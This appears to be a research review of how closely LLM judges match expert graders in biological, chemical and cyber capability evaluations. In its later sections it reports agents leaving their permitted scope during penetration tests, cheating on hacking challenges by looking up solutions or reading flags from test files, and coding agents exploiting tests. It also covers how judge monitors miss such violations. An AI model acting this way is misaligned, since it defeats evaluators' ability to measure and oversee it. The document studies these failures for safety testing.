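Some apparent uncertainty is just missing information. HealthBench labels questions by whether they lack context or are ambiguous, and by whether the medicine is unsettled. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians split on 28.0% of cases with missing context or ambiguous wording, 13.4% of cases where only the medicine was unsettled, and 13.2% of cases without any uncertainty. Perhaps physicians can agree that a reply handles an open question sensibly even if none of them knows the answer.

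An answer to the chromatography question leaves a similar gap if it says "use less solvent" but not how much less. One grader may assume that the pupil will keep the liquid below the spot, and another may not. A rubric that states what graders may assume would remove that disagreement, but not the uncertainty about whether the fix would work when the pupil tries it. Experts who share a mistaken assumption will also still agree with each other.

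### Why a plan with a good grade can still fail

A plan's success depends on the person carrying it out, the equipment and some luck. A pupil who smears the spot will fail even with a correct chromatography answer, and one who has done the experiment before may succeed with an incomplete answer. A grade covers only the text, even when the rubric includes whether the plan would work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test of what models add in the laboratory, a randomized trial with 153 novices who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour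 sessions to work on five tasks that model how a laboratory produces a virus from a known genetic sequence. They got objectives but no protocols, and had to choose the materials themselves.

Laboratory instruments and DNA sequencing determined whether participants succeeded. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The primary outcome, fixed in advance, was completing all three core tasks. Four people with models did so (5.2%), as did five without them (6.6%).

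This result doesn't show that the models were useless, because so few people finished that the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

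For text grades, the trial by Hong and colleagues mainly shows that a high score on written questions is not an estimate of how often novices will succeed. The trial used models that did well on biology tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test. The benefit to novices is much clearer on written and computer-based tasks. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, access to models raised novices' accuracy on such tasks in biology from about 5% to over 17%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 27.7%, more than the experts.

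The trial measured what people achieved, not how often a plan with a given grade worked, so it doesn't show that experts or judges overrate plans. Some failures did begin with the text. Models often proposed wrong sequences and materials for the cloning task, and a competent grader might have caught those errors. But both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests they also struggled with things that are easier to show than to write down. The trial also can't show what a skilled user or a newer model would achieve.

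Forecasts made for the trial are more direct evidence that expert judgment can be wrong. Subject experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the group with models to complete the core tasks. The second forecast was about five times the actual rate. Some rubrics require graders to make a similar judgment, although grading a protocol is not the same as predicting what novices will do. In the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark, for example, the top completeness score means that an answer has enough detail to carry out the task successfully.

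### Scoring by what happens

Testers can avoid relying on opinion by checking a plan's result instead of its text, as Liu and colleagues do in ABC-Bench. In the robot task, an agent's script has to join pieces of DNA, and a simulator checks the script's materials and volumes. The agent gets partial credit for each criterion it meets. The same script always gets the same score, and no grader's strictness or specialty affects it.

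The team also ran scripts by OpenAI's o4-mini-high on a real robot with a standard commercial kit. A person gave the model the kit's instructions and photographs of the robot's deck, and passed back any error messages until the script ran. Sequencing confirmed the expected DNA in all three experiments, which is encouraging but compatible with a true success rate as low as about 29%.

The model did better in the laboratory than in the simulator. Liu and colleagues suspect this is because it didn't always check its work in the simulator, whereas in the laboratory the person kept returning errors for it to fix. So even a score based on outcomes depends on the test conditions. A single failure is also weak evidence against a plan, since a plan that works half the time has a one in eight chance of failing three times in a row.

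People still decide what counts as success. Hong and colleagues lowered the threshold for one task because the original didn't suit the experimental conditions. They did so after their trial had ended, but before they knew which participants belonged to which group.

Cyber testers can often use similar checks, but nobody can responsibly carry out a biological attack plan to check the judge's grade. Testers could instead have experts and a judge grade harmless protocols, then run the protocols to see who was right when the two disagreed. The results might not transfer fully to hazardous plans. Ackerman and colleagues point out that the public record on dangerous pathogens contains less about laboratory work and more about past weapons programmes than the record on harmless ones. A model may therefore perform differently on the two, and so may a judge that learned from the same record.

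## How closely do judges match experts on biological and chemical outputs?

GPT-4.1 came fairly close to experts when it graded with rubrics that biologists had written for the task. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, did much worse when it scored how dangerous an output was on a general scale. Both the judge and the task differ between these cases, so this comparison alone doesn't show which one explains the gap. Most of the judges that experts have checked are old, and the models that testers use today may do better.

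### Answers checked against a list

Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models for RAND in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*. The models answered knowledge questions and wrote protocols for common laboratory techniques that someone could also use to create stand-ins for biological threats. A language-model judge scored the results with the team's rubrics. The study is old enough that GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus scored highest. In preliminary checks, the judge reached parity with human experts, but Persaud and colleagues called for a more rigorous study of its accuracy.

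They also wanted their rubrics to deal better with the order of steps, which grading by list handles poorly. For example, a pupil who stands the paper strip in the solvent before adding the leaf extract has carried out every step of the chromatography experiment, but no colours will climb the paper.

Dev and colleagues reused RAND's 48 biology questions in April 2026. Each question has a grading list, and each item on it earns one point or none. Three biologists with doctorates had graded one answer to each question, and the researchers used the average of those grades as the standard.

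The table gives each grader's normalized mean absolute error against that standard. In the middle column, a single prompt contained the whole list. In the right-hand column, the judge got a separate prompt for each item.

| Grader | Whole list at once | One item at a time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.120 | 0.144 |
| GPT-4o | 0.131 | 0.146 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.152 | 0.136 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.175 | 0.148 |
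| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.263 | 0.155 |
| Research assistants | 0.187 | – |

An error of 0.120 means that, on a question with ten items, GPT-4.1's score was typically a little over one item away from the biologists' average. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.086 to 0.163, so GPT-4o may well be just as accurate. The three smaller models did better when given one item at a time, perhaps because they cannot reliably handle many criteria in one prompt.

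More elaborate prompts didn't help much. When a model first rewrote the rubric in more detail, GPT-4.1's error was 0.129. Software that searched automatically for a better prompt produced an error of 0.122 with GPT-4.1 but 0.283 with GPT-4o.

RAND estimated the savings from automated grading using the time and pay of three research assistants who were not experts. In a simple regression, GPT-4.1's error was 0.053 lower than theirs, a statistically significant difference. After Dev and colleagues added a term for each grader, the gap shrank to 0.015 with a standard error of 0.021, which is consistent with no difference.

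The adjusted figure of 0.015 is probably the judge's lead over one fairly accurate assistant. A regression with a term for each grader needs one grader as its baseline, and the baseline error here is 0.137, well below the assistants' average. Dev and colleagues also calculated that their sample could reliably detect only differences of 0.080 or more, so the study can't establish that the judge and the assistants are equally accurate. They describe the comparison as a small pilot.

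An error of 0.120 doesn't show whether the judge gives too many points or too few. Dev and colleagues also don't report how much the three biologists differed. They note that wrong expert grades and ambiguous questions may account for some of the remaining error.

The quality of the answers is a bigger problem, because all 48 came from Mistral-7B, a small open model from 2023. Weak answers tend to leave items out, and a grader needs little biology to notice an omission, which would explain how non-experts could get within 0.187 of the experts. A strong answer would probably mention nearly every item but might still get a crucial condition wrong. The rubric awards a point for mentioning an item, so the test gives little indication of how well a judge would grade advanced work.

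### Logs of what an agent did

Seven models, run as agents, each made ten attempts to order DNA, and one of three doctoral-level biologists graded each of the 70 logs from 0 to 6. As a judge, GPT-4.1 differed from the biologist by only about a quarter of a point on average (an error of 0.038), while GPT-4o mini differed by more than half a point (0.105).

A log may be easier to grade than a protocol because it records what happened, such as a supplier's system rejecting an order. With a protocol, the grader has to predict whether the steps would work.

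The logs' scores may also have varied little, which makes a low error easier to achieve. With the automatically optimized prompt, four different models had exactly the same error, 0.188, and their comparisons with the baseline judge had the same standard error. The simplest explanation is that all four gave every log the same score. If so, a grader that ignored the logs would have an error of 0.188, and GPT-4.1's error of 0.038 is about four-fifths lower. That is still a good result, but comparing 0.038 with the maximum possible error of 1 would overstate it. Only one biologist graded each log, so the set also has no measure of agreement between experts to compare the judges with.

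### Deciding whether a protocol would work

The UK AI Security Institute got much less encouraging results with complete protocols. *Long-Form Tasks*, by Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, describes a test from before February 2025. The test used the harmless task of writing full instructions for making a petunia resistant to a pesticide without letting the new gene spread to other plants.

The judge scored each protocol from 0 to 10. To reach a level, a protocol had to meet every criterion for that level and all lower levels. A score under 5 meant something essential was missing, and the Institute called any protocol scoring 5 or more feasible. The judge graded each protocol ten times, and the median was its final score.

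By this measure, 86% of the protocols from OpenAI's o1-preview and 61% of those from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet were feasible. Experts then graded a small subset of the feasible protocols and gave more than 70% of them a lower score than the judge had. If all those downgrades had crossed the threshold of 5, and the same share applied to o1-preview, its feasible share would have fallen from 86% to about 26%. The real drop was probably smaller, since a protocol downgraded from 8 to 6 would still count as feasible.

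Many of the downgraded protocols referred to a generic vector (the piece of DNA that carries a new gene into the plant), although the rubric required them to name a specific one. The experts followed the rubric closely and did not use their own discretion. The judge was given the requirement but applied it too leniently, so this disagreement had little to do with its knowledge of biology. Grading each protocol ten times couldn't correct the leniency because it was consistent.

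It is less clear whether the protocols would have failed. Pencharz and colleagues ask whether naming the vector makes success more likely, given how general the task was. A plan counted as a false pass under the rubric may therefore be workable, and the rubric too strict. If experts decide that naming the vector doesn't help, they can delete the requirement. Otherwise they can add a sentence to the rubric saying that a generic vector is wrong.

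The check also covered only protocols that the judge had called feasible, so it couldn't reveal any false fails. Pencharz and colleagues expect some, because the judge gives low scores to valid methods that the rubric doesn't list. They also found that the judge occasionally credited a protocol with information it didn't contain. After several rounds of work on the rubric and prompt, the judge's scores correlated strongly with the experts' grades, but little of that work carried over to the next task. Even with a strong correlation, there can be a large offset between the judge's scores and the experts' grades, as the five plans showed.

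Overly generous reading is a problem in chemistry too. *ScienceArena* (2026), a set of science olympiad problems, draws on comments by human graders. The chemistry graders often gave no marks to an answer with the right terms if they couldn't reconstruct one specific molecule from it. The test's developers made this a rule for their judge, which must score only what is explicitly present and not fill in missing structures. The judge may give partial credit for reasoning that follows from an earlier mistake, but only if the mistaken structure was concrete and chemically possible. A rule like this addresses the petunia problem directly, but it could also wrongly fail a brief answer that leaves out something obvious.

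Experts can also check a judge by reviewing its reasons. In *From Intention To Implementation* (2024), three experts reviewed a judge's grades and explanations for 18 biomedical protocols written by a GPT-4o-based system. They considered the judge accurate in 80.4% of cases on average, with a range of 71.3% to 91.1% depending on which quality it was assessing. The experts mostly agreed with one another, and their kappa for correctness was 0.95.

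These accuracy figures are probably too favourable. An expert who has seen a grade and a plausible argument for it may accept a judgment they wouldn't have made alone, and three experts who read the same argument may agree partly because of it. All 18 protocols also addressed the same research objective.

*LabCompiler* (2026), a paper on turning imperfect protocols into steps that people and machines can carry out, describes a better design. Two experts independently scored each sampled response with the judge's rubric, without knowing the judge's score or which model wrote the response. The eight experts in the pool had 3 to 5 years of relevant biological research or laboratory experience.

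### Scoring how dangerous an output is

*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed comparison on outputs that are themselves hazardous. Its framework tests commercial models on chemical and biological topics, with GPT-4o-mini as the main judge. The framework uses two scales from 0 to 100, and a high score means something different on each.

The defence scale applies to dialogues in which an automated attacker presses a model for dangerous information over five rounds. A high score means the model resisted. The harm scale applies to answers from models that complied with a request. It is the sum of four scores, each out of 25: how complete the answer is, how workable it is, how easy the necessary resources are to get, and how far it goes beyond public sources. A higher total means a more dangerous answer.

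Three experts in chemical and biological safety independently scored 50 dialogues and 50 answers. They didn't know which model had produced an output or what score the judge had given it.

| | Defence scale | Harm scale |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among experts (ICC) | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Agreement of judge with expert average (ICC) | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Rank correlation of judge with expert average | 0.78 | 0.63 |
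| Experts' average score | 58.7 | 42.0 |
| Judge's average score | 82.5 | 60.4 |
| Offset | +23.8 | +18.4 |
| Limits of agreement | −28 to 75 | −14 to 50 |

Both offsets are positive, but they have opposite implications for safety. On the defence scale, the judge rated the models' resistance to the attacker higher than the experts did, so it understated the danger. On the harm scale, it rated the answers' usefulness to an attacker higher than the experts did, so it overstated the danger. A tester who combines the two scales without correcting them can't assume that the errors cancel out, because a model may refuse nearly everything or almost nothing.

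The judge's score for a single output is a poor guide to the experts' score. If the judge gives an answer 60 points for harm, the limits of agreement put the experts' average between 10 and 74. On the defence scale, the limits are so wide that a judge's score of 80 is compatible with almost any expert score.

The experts agreed too closely for their disagreement to explain the offset between judge and expert scores. One expert was stricter than the other two and never used the top of the harm scale. When Jin and colleagues stretched that expert's harm scores to cover the full range, agreement among the experts rose from 0.85 to 0.91 and the offset fell from 18.4 to 15.4. The strict expert therefore accounts for about 3 points of the offset.

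The experts agreed least about how far an answer went beyond public sources. Their averages for this component were 4.4, 4.1 and 9.8 out of 25. This component matters because an answer that only repeats a textbook gives an attacker little they couldn't find themselves.

GPT-4o-mini seems to have overrated novelty. Across the full set of answers, its average score for each of the 12 tested models was between 11.7 and 14.4, higher than any of the three experts' averages on the sample. Perhaps a small model retains too little of the published literature to recognise ideas that are already in it.

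### Larger errors on low scores

The offset also depends on how dangerous the output is. Jin and colleagues grouped the outputs by the verdict that most of the experts had given:

| Experts' verdict | Median offset, defence scale | Median offset, harm scale |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | +3.5 | +31.7 |
| Borderline | +33.2 | +25.5 |
| Unsafe | +46.0 | +2.3 |

They describe this as failing in opposite directions, which is true in terms of danger. But the scores follow the same pattern on both scales. The judge most overrated the outputs that deserved low scores, which were unsafe dialogues on the defence scale and safe answers on the harm scale. If the judge rarely gives low scores, that alone would explain both columns.

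Some of this pattern could be a statistical artefact. If the experts happen to score a dialogue too low, it is more likely to count as unsafe, and its offset also increases. Grouping the dialogues by the judge's verdict avoids this problem, and the offset still rises, from 17 points on the 31 dialogues that the judge called safe to 31 points on the 11 borderline ones and 40 points on the 8 unsafe ones. So the pattern on the defence scale seems real. The judge gives no verdict on the harm scale, so the same check isn't possible there.

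For a safety tester, the judge's errors on the defence scale are more serious than those on the harm scale. The judge scores models that resist nearly correctly but scores models that give in far too generously, so it could hide the failures the test is meant to find. On the harm scale, it scores the most dangerous answers about right but makes harmless ones look dangerous. An answer that the experts consider safe and score at 30 would typically get about 62 from the judge, wrongly putting it above a threshold of 60.

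Subtracting 18.4 from every harm score would therefore overcorrect the dangerous answers and undercorrect the harmless ones. Jin and colleagues instead tried isotonic recalibration, which maps the judge's scores to the experts' scores with a fitted curve that never falls. The models' average harm scores ranged from 69.3 to 78.0 before the correction and from 51.5 to 56.1 after it, so the gap between the highest and lowest model shrank from 8.6 points to 4.6.

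The order of the models stayed much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.92. But this kind of correction can't improve the order of individual answers. A curve that never falls can tie two answers but can't reverse their order, so if the judge scores a harmless answer above a dangerous one, the correction can't rank the dangerous one higher.

### Can an inaccurate judge still rank models?

Jin and colleagues report the uncorrected scores and use them only to compare models with one another, because the judge roughly preserved the experts' order. This comparison is reasonable if the offset between judge and expert scores is about the same for every model. The expert check is too small to establish that, since it covered only 50 answers, or about four for each of the 12 models.

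A comparison with five other judges suggests that the offset varies by model. On a sample of 360 answers, GPT-4o-mini scored outputs from GPT models 7.9 points higher than the other judges did on average. For the other model families, the difference was between 1.4 and 2.6 points. This looks like self-preference, although here it makes OpenAI's models seem more dangerous. The comparison doesn't involve experts, so GPT-4o-mini may instead be right about GPT outputs while the other judges underrate them.

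Whichever scores are right, the difference is large enough to affect the ranking, because the models' averages span only 8.6 points. GPT-5.4 has the fifth-highest harm score of the 12 models, but it drops to eighth or ninth if we subtract from each model's score the amount by which GPT-4o-mini scored that model's family higher than the other judges did. This calculation is rough, since the 7.9 points for GPT models are an average over several of them. Still, small differences in harm between families don't deserve much weight.

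The defence ranking depends less on the choice of judge than the harm ranking does. GPT-4o-mini's ranking of the models on defence correlates at 0.988 with the ranking based on the average of the five other judges, compared with 0.776 for harm.

On individual answers, GPT-4o-mini's harm scores correlated at 0.63 with the experts' scores but at only 0.42 to 0.58 with the other judges'. Jin and colleagues attribute this partly to the subjectivity of grading how useful an open-ended protocol would be. But the experts' agreement on the same scale was 0.85, which counts against that explanation. It seems more likely that the judges lacked some knowledge the experts shared, or that they understood the rubric differently.

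### The judge or the task?

The studies in which a judge scored answers, logs or protocols and experts then scored them too differ in almost every respect:

| Study | Judge | Graded outputs | Experts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dev and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 48 biology answers by a weak model | three per answer | normalized error 0.120 |
| Dev and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 70 DNA-ordering logs by seven models | one per log | normalized error 0.038 |
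| Pencharz and colleagues | a language model, median of ten runs | harmless protocols by strong models of 2024 | typically two per protocol | experts lowered over 70% of the passing scores they checked |
| Jin and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 50 dialogues with commercial models | three per dialogue | rank correlation 0.78, offset +23.8 |
| Jin and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 50 answers by commercial models | three per answer | rank correlation 0.63, offset +18.4 |

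RAND's and FUSE's results are easier to compare as normalized mean absolute errors. A mean absolute error can't be smaller than the offset, so GPT-4o-mini's normalized error in FUSE was at least 0.18 for harm and 0.24 for defence. If the differences are normally distributed, the limits of agreement imply errors of about 0.21 and 0.29.

GPT-4o mini had an error of 0.175 on RAND's biology answers, where it could work through a list, only slightly better than its result on the harm scale. GPT-4.1's error was about a third lower than GPT-4o mini's on those biology answers and almost two-thirds lower on the DNA-ordering logs. So a good part of the gap between RAND's best result and the harm scores in FUSE probably comes from using a small judge. The defence scale seems to have been harder for GPT-4o mini than either of RAND's tests.

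A detailed rubric does not guarantee accurate grading. In the petunia task, the criteria were very specific, yet the judge still passed protocols that didn't meet them. This apparently happened less in RAND's test, and the quality of the outputs may explain the difference. Mistral-7B, the model in RAND's test, probably left many items out, whereas the stronger models in the petunia task mentioned a vector without saying which one. A judge has to read more strictly to notice that a required item is too vague than to notice that it is missing. If that is the main difficulty, judges may become less reliable as the tested models improve, even with the same rubric.

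Stronger judges might compensate for this, but the evidence on them comes from an easier task. For *ChemExplain* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated 600 harmless chemistry questions on criteria such as whether the wrong options were plausible and whether there was only one right answer. Average agreement with human experts who rated the same questions was 0.92 for GPT-5.2, 0.94 for Claude and 0.95 for Gemini.

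Those figures are Gwet's AC2, which corrects for chance differently from kappa and can be much higher when most items get the same rating. In the earlier example of 100 plans, kappa was 0.44, but AC2 would be 0.88. If most of the chemistry questions were good, much of the agreement could come from judges and experts both giving high ratings. The results show that three frontier models from different companies can apply the same chemistry criteria about equally well, but not whether any of them can distinguish a workable protocol from one with a fatal error.

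None of these studies had several experts check how a 2026 frontier judge grades hazardous plans. OpenAI's comparison of its judge with one trusted biosecurity expert can reveal disagreements worth investigating, but not how often a second expert would also have disagreed with the judge in those cases.

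## How closely do judges match experts on cyber outputs?

In the best result so far, judges matched a security expert with a weighted kappa of 0.94. But judges in cyber studies mostly grade logs of what an agent did, or reports on break-ins that the testers staged, so the facts are already known. Very little evidence exists on how well judges grade attack plans that nobody has carried out, which are more like biological protocols.

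### What a program can verify

Many cyber tests hide a flag, a sequence of letters and numbers, inside a simulated system. In tests run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the agent has to find the flag through a series of attacks, and a program can then compare the agent's answer with the correct flag. A program can also run an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) against an isolated copy of the target and check whether it has the intended effect.

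These checks leave other questions open:

| Question | What usually settles it |
|---|---|
| Did the agent submit the right flag? | a program |
| Did the exploit work on the test system? | a program |
| Did it use the intended flaw? | sometimes a reader of the log |
| How far did a failed attempt get? | a reader with a list of milestones |
| Did the agent stay within its permitted scope? | mostly a reader of the whole log |
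| Was the success genuine? | a reader of the whole log |
| Would an untried attack plan work? | an expert's prediction |

A correct flag doesn't show how the agent got it. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) cites a project that trained agents on 486 successful runs and confirmed each success by the flag alone. Any shortcut in those runs could have become part of the training.

### Grading a penetration test with yes-or-no questions

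Professional penetration testers also have to avoid causing damage, stay within the client's rules and often remain unnoticed. *PentestJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a judge could grade all of this. The agent being graded ran on GPT-4.1 and tried to gain administrator control over part of a practice network of five Windows machines. The judges graded three of its attempts, which averaged 138 tool calls (commands and other actions the agent takes through software).

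The rubric is a tree. It divides the penetration test into objectives, operational security (caution and stealth), and tradecraft (thoroughness and the ability to adapt). Each branch divides further, down to yes-or-no criteria such as whether the agent left a certain machine alone. A criterion scores 1 or 0, and each branch gets the weighted average of the scores below it.

Suppose objectives have a weight of 2 and the other two branches a weight of 1 each. An agent that scores 1 for objectives and 0.5 for each of the others gets (2 × 1 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.75. If the judge wrongly fails one of two equally weighted objectives, the total drops to 0.5. The same mistake in operational security would lower it only to 0.625. The study's F1 scores count both mistakes equally, so they don't measure how accurate the agent's total score is.

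The judge assesses one criterion at a time. Some logs are too long for a model to read at once, so the judge gets tools to search the agent's commands and their results, open individual steps and save notes. Experts with years of experience in penetration testing graded the same criteria, and their grades served as the standard. These are the results for eight of the 13 judges:

| Judge | F1, overall | F1, objectives | F1, operational security | F1, tradecraft | Cost per log |
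|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.79 | $8.95 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.80 | $5.15 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.66 | $1.81 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.60 | $0.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.41 | $14.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.16 | $0.16 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.73 | $0.42 |
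| o3-mini | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.34 | $0.13 |

A judge that answered at random had an overall F1 of 0.49.

The overall column isn't comparable with the other three. If all four used the same formula, the overall F1 would lie between the lowest and highest F1 of the three types, but Flash-Lite has 0.72 overall and at most 0.56 on any type. Presumably the overall column averages the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met", while the other columns give only one of these.

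Comparisons within a column are safer. Scores vary most in the operational security column, where both GPT-4.1 models did well and Claude 3.5 Haiku failed almost completely. Caldwell and colleagues suggest that these criteria require knowledge of what a security tool does to the target, which is often missing from the log. However, objectives make up most of the rubric, so the operational security scores may depend on only a few criteria.

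The judges made three kinds of mistakes. Many of the open models checked only a handful of steps for a forbidden account and concluded that the agent had never touched it, although more than a hundred steps remained. Some leading models confused two kinds of password attack that practitioners distinguish. Claude Sonnet 4 added its own requirement to an item on whether the agent had avoided repeating scans, and failed the agent for scanning too little. More specific wording in the rubric fixed the last two problems, so they came at least partly from the original wording.

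Caldwell and colleagues conclude that weaker and cheaper models can assess stronger agents. Flash-Lite's overall F1 of 0.72 supports this, but its scores by type are poor. GPT-4.1 mini is a better example. When it graded the full GPT-4.1, its F1 was at least 0.68 on every type, and it cost less than a tenth as much as the larger model does as a judge. However, the agent was a 2025 model, so its mistakes may have been easier to recognise than those of today's agents.

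The main weakness is the small sample of three logs. Each judge graded each log five times, and the published intervals come from those repeats, so they measure how consistent a judge is but not how well it would do on other logs. Caldwell and colleagues also gave no error rate for the experts because similarly skilled graders hadn't disagreed. The experts had helped write the rubric, so they knew what each criterion meant, and other penetration testers might have read some criteria differently.

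### Did the agent stay within scope?

A later study by largely the same team, *ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026), found considerable disagreement among professionals. Five penetration testers each labelled all 4,897 tool calls in 100 logs as inside or outside the scope the user had set. They were unanimous on 88.1% of calls, but only 7.7% of calls were violations, so most of that agreement was about calls that were in scope. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.64.

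To estimate the expert ceiling, the team compared each expert with the majority of the other four. The experts' F1 scores averaged 0.78 and ranged from 0.63 to 0.89. The best of eight judges, the open model GLM-5.2, reached 0.66 against the majority of all five experts, and Claude Opus 4.8 reached 0.60. The best judge scored below the average expert but slightly above the expert who agreed least with the others.

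GLM-5.2 caught about 325 of the roughly 377 violations (86%), but it also raised about 290 false alarms, so only 53% of its flags were correct. When the judges saw only a general policy and the proposed call, without the user's request, seven of the eight missed almost every violation.

In *ScopeBench*, Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026) used the same 100 logs and expert labels to check a judge on an easier question, whether the agent had left its scope at any point in the run. This judge, Claude Sonnet 5, could search the complete log and had a rubric that listed what was forbidden. It flagged all 74 logs in which most experts saw a violation and 9 of the other 26, for an F1 of 0.94.

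Factors other than a better judge could also explain the rise from 0.66 to 0.94. Because 74% of the logs contained a violation, a judge that flagged every log would have had an F1 of 0.85. Flagging every individual call would have scored only 0.14. A judge can also miss a subtle violation and still grade the whole log correctly if it spots an obvious one elsewhere. Kappa for the whole logs is about 0.74, which is good but less striking than the F1. The judge may also do worse on new logs, because the team had access to these 100 while developing the rubric.

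Most of the judge's apparent errors were on logs where the experts disagreed with each other. Its verdict differed from theirs on one of the 68 logs where all five experts agreed. Eight of its nine false alarms were on logs that one or two experts had also flagged.

ScopeBench also shows how many violations a program misses. In its 30 tasks, an agent can reach the flag only by breaking a rule, so submitting a correct flag proves a violation. Checking the submitted flags found 227 violations in 1,440 runs. The judge read the other 1,213 runs and marked 331 of them as violations. In 46 of those, the agent had found the flag but not submitted it, so a program could confirm the violation by searching the log.

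One security expert then labelled 100 of the runs without a submitted flag, without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge had marked half of these runs as violations. The expert confirmed 36 of those 50 and found no violations in the other 50. At that rate, about 93 of the judge's 331 extra violations would be false alarms, and the true total would be about 465 instead of 558. The judge may also have missed some violations, because finding none in 50 runs is compatible with violations in up to about 6% of the runs it labelled clean, or roughly 50 of 882.

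### Was the success genuine?

An agent can also get the right flag by looking up a published solution or finding the answer in the test's files. Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 hacking challenges, each under three sets of instructions. When the instructions did not forbid cheating, 78 of 210 successes (37.1%) involved it.

They looked for cheating in four stages:

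1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each log and classified the agent's actions.
2. A program searched the logs for suspicious patterns, such as a web search that named the competition a challenge came from.
3. The judge looked again at any suspicious action it had not flagged.
4. A person settled the remaining disagreements, spot-checked verdicts of medium confidence and checked the actions that the judge or program had flagged.

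The judge and the program made different mistakes. The judge sometimes overlooked a suspicious step in logs of more than 100 messages, and the average log had about 111. The program found such steps but couldn't interpret them. A command that reads the flag is cheating if the agent runs it on the test's own files, but may be the goal of the attack if the agent runs it on the target. The judge was better at telling these cases apart.

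The human review makes the reported cases more credible, but it wasn't an independent test of the judge. If the judge and the program both flagged nothing in a log, the researchers generally accepted that result without anyone reading it, so they could have missed cheating that neither detected. Kouremetis and colleagues also did not measure the judge's accuracy in advance, relying instead on the results in ScopeJudge. Those results are not very reassuring for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which found 81% of scope violations when it saw the request and the proposed call, but only 44% when it also saw the full history. Cheating may be easier to recognise than a scope violation, but the ScopeJudge results can't establish that.

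The definition of cheating matters as much as the judge's accuracy. The agents could search the web and had no instruction against it, but looking up a solution still counted as cheating. AISI counts only actions that go outside a task's scope or that its rules explicitly prohibit. CAISI, the US government centre that tests AI models, searched its logs with a language model and had people validate every successful case it reported. Human validation guards against false alarms but doesn't reveal cases the model missed.

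In dangerous-capability tests, removing every cheated success can also make a model look much less capable than it is. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 of the 23 challenges without an anti-cheating instruction, but only 8 of those successes were clean. After a plain instruction not to cheat, it passed 20, all of them clean. When a judge identifies a shortcut, the agent therefore has to try the challenge again without it before testers can tell what it can do.

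*Shortcutting the Fix* (2026) measures agreement on a similar task in software engineering. It compares a judge with human annotators on 400 runs in which a coding agent might have exploited its test. The judge and the annotators agreed on whether the agent had tried to exploit the test in 87.8% of runs, and on whether it had succeeded in 82.3%. Agreement on success fell to 70% when the agent had no network access and no instruction to behave well, mostly because the judge marked runs as successful that the annotators didn't. Two of the paper's authors split the annotation tasks between them, so the study doesn't show how often experts would agree with each other.

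### How far did a failed attempt get?

A flag check scores an agent that breaks into a system but fails to find the flag the same as one that does nothing. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) describes a judge that awards partial credit for milestones, such as gaining access to a machine or recovering a certain file. The judge reads a summary of the log, so it probably misses any progress the summary leaves out. The researchers first had people rate 60 logs to check that human graders could apply the milestones consistently.

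The milestones specify results, not methods, so an agent can use an unexpected method and still get credit. *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents* (2025) instead has its judge compare each run with an expert's written solution on six criteria. In one example, an agent whose approach closely matched the expert's got full marks. This method gives more detail about the agent's reasoning, but it could wrongly mark down an agent that found a different working attack.

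### Reports on a staged break-in

The closest agreement between a judge and an expert comes from a defensive task. For *SecRespond*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) broke into ten of their own cloud machines and saved a copy of each disk. Agents then had to work out what had happened from the disk and some security alerts, and write reports and a plan to repair the damage.

Security experts divided the task into 280 checkpoints, each covering a specific issue that a good report should find or fix. On each checkpoint, a report can earn up to three points for detection (finding the problem, giving enough evidence and identifying the cause) and up to two for planning (proposing a correct and complete repair). Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro graded every report, and the final score was the average of their grades.

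To check the judges, one security expert graded ten agents' work on each of 60 checkpoints without seeing the judges' scores. The expert's and judges' scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.96 and a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.94. The mean absolute error was 0.15 points, which is 5% of the detection scale and 7.5% of the planning scale. The judges were slightly stricter than the expert.

Pairs of judges gave the same score on only 72% to 75% of checkpoints, so their scores differed by at least 0.25 points on average. The expert was closer to the judges' average than the judges were to one another. Wang and colleagues identify strictness as the main difference between the judges, and averaging reduces the effect of any one judge's strictness. The result supports using the three judges together, and any one alone would probably match the expert less closely.

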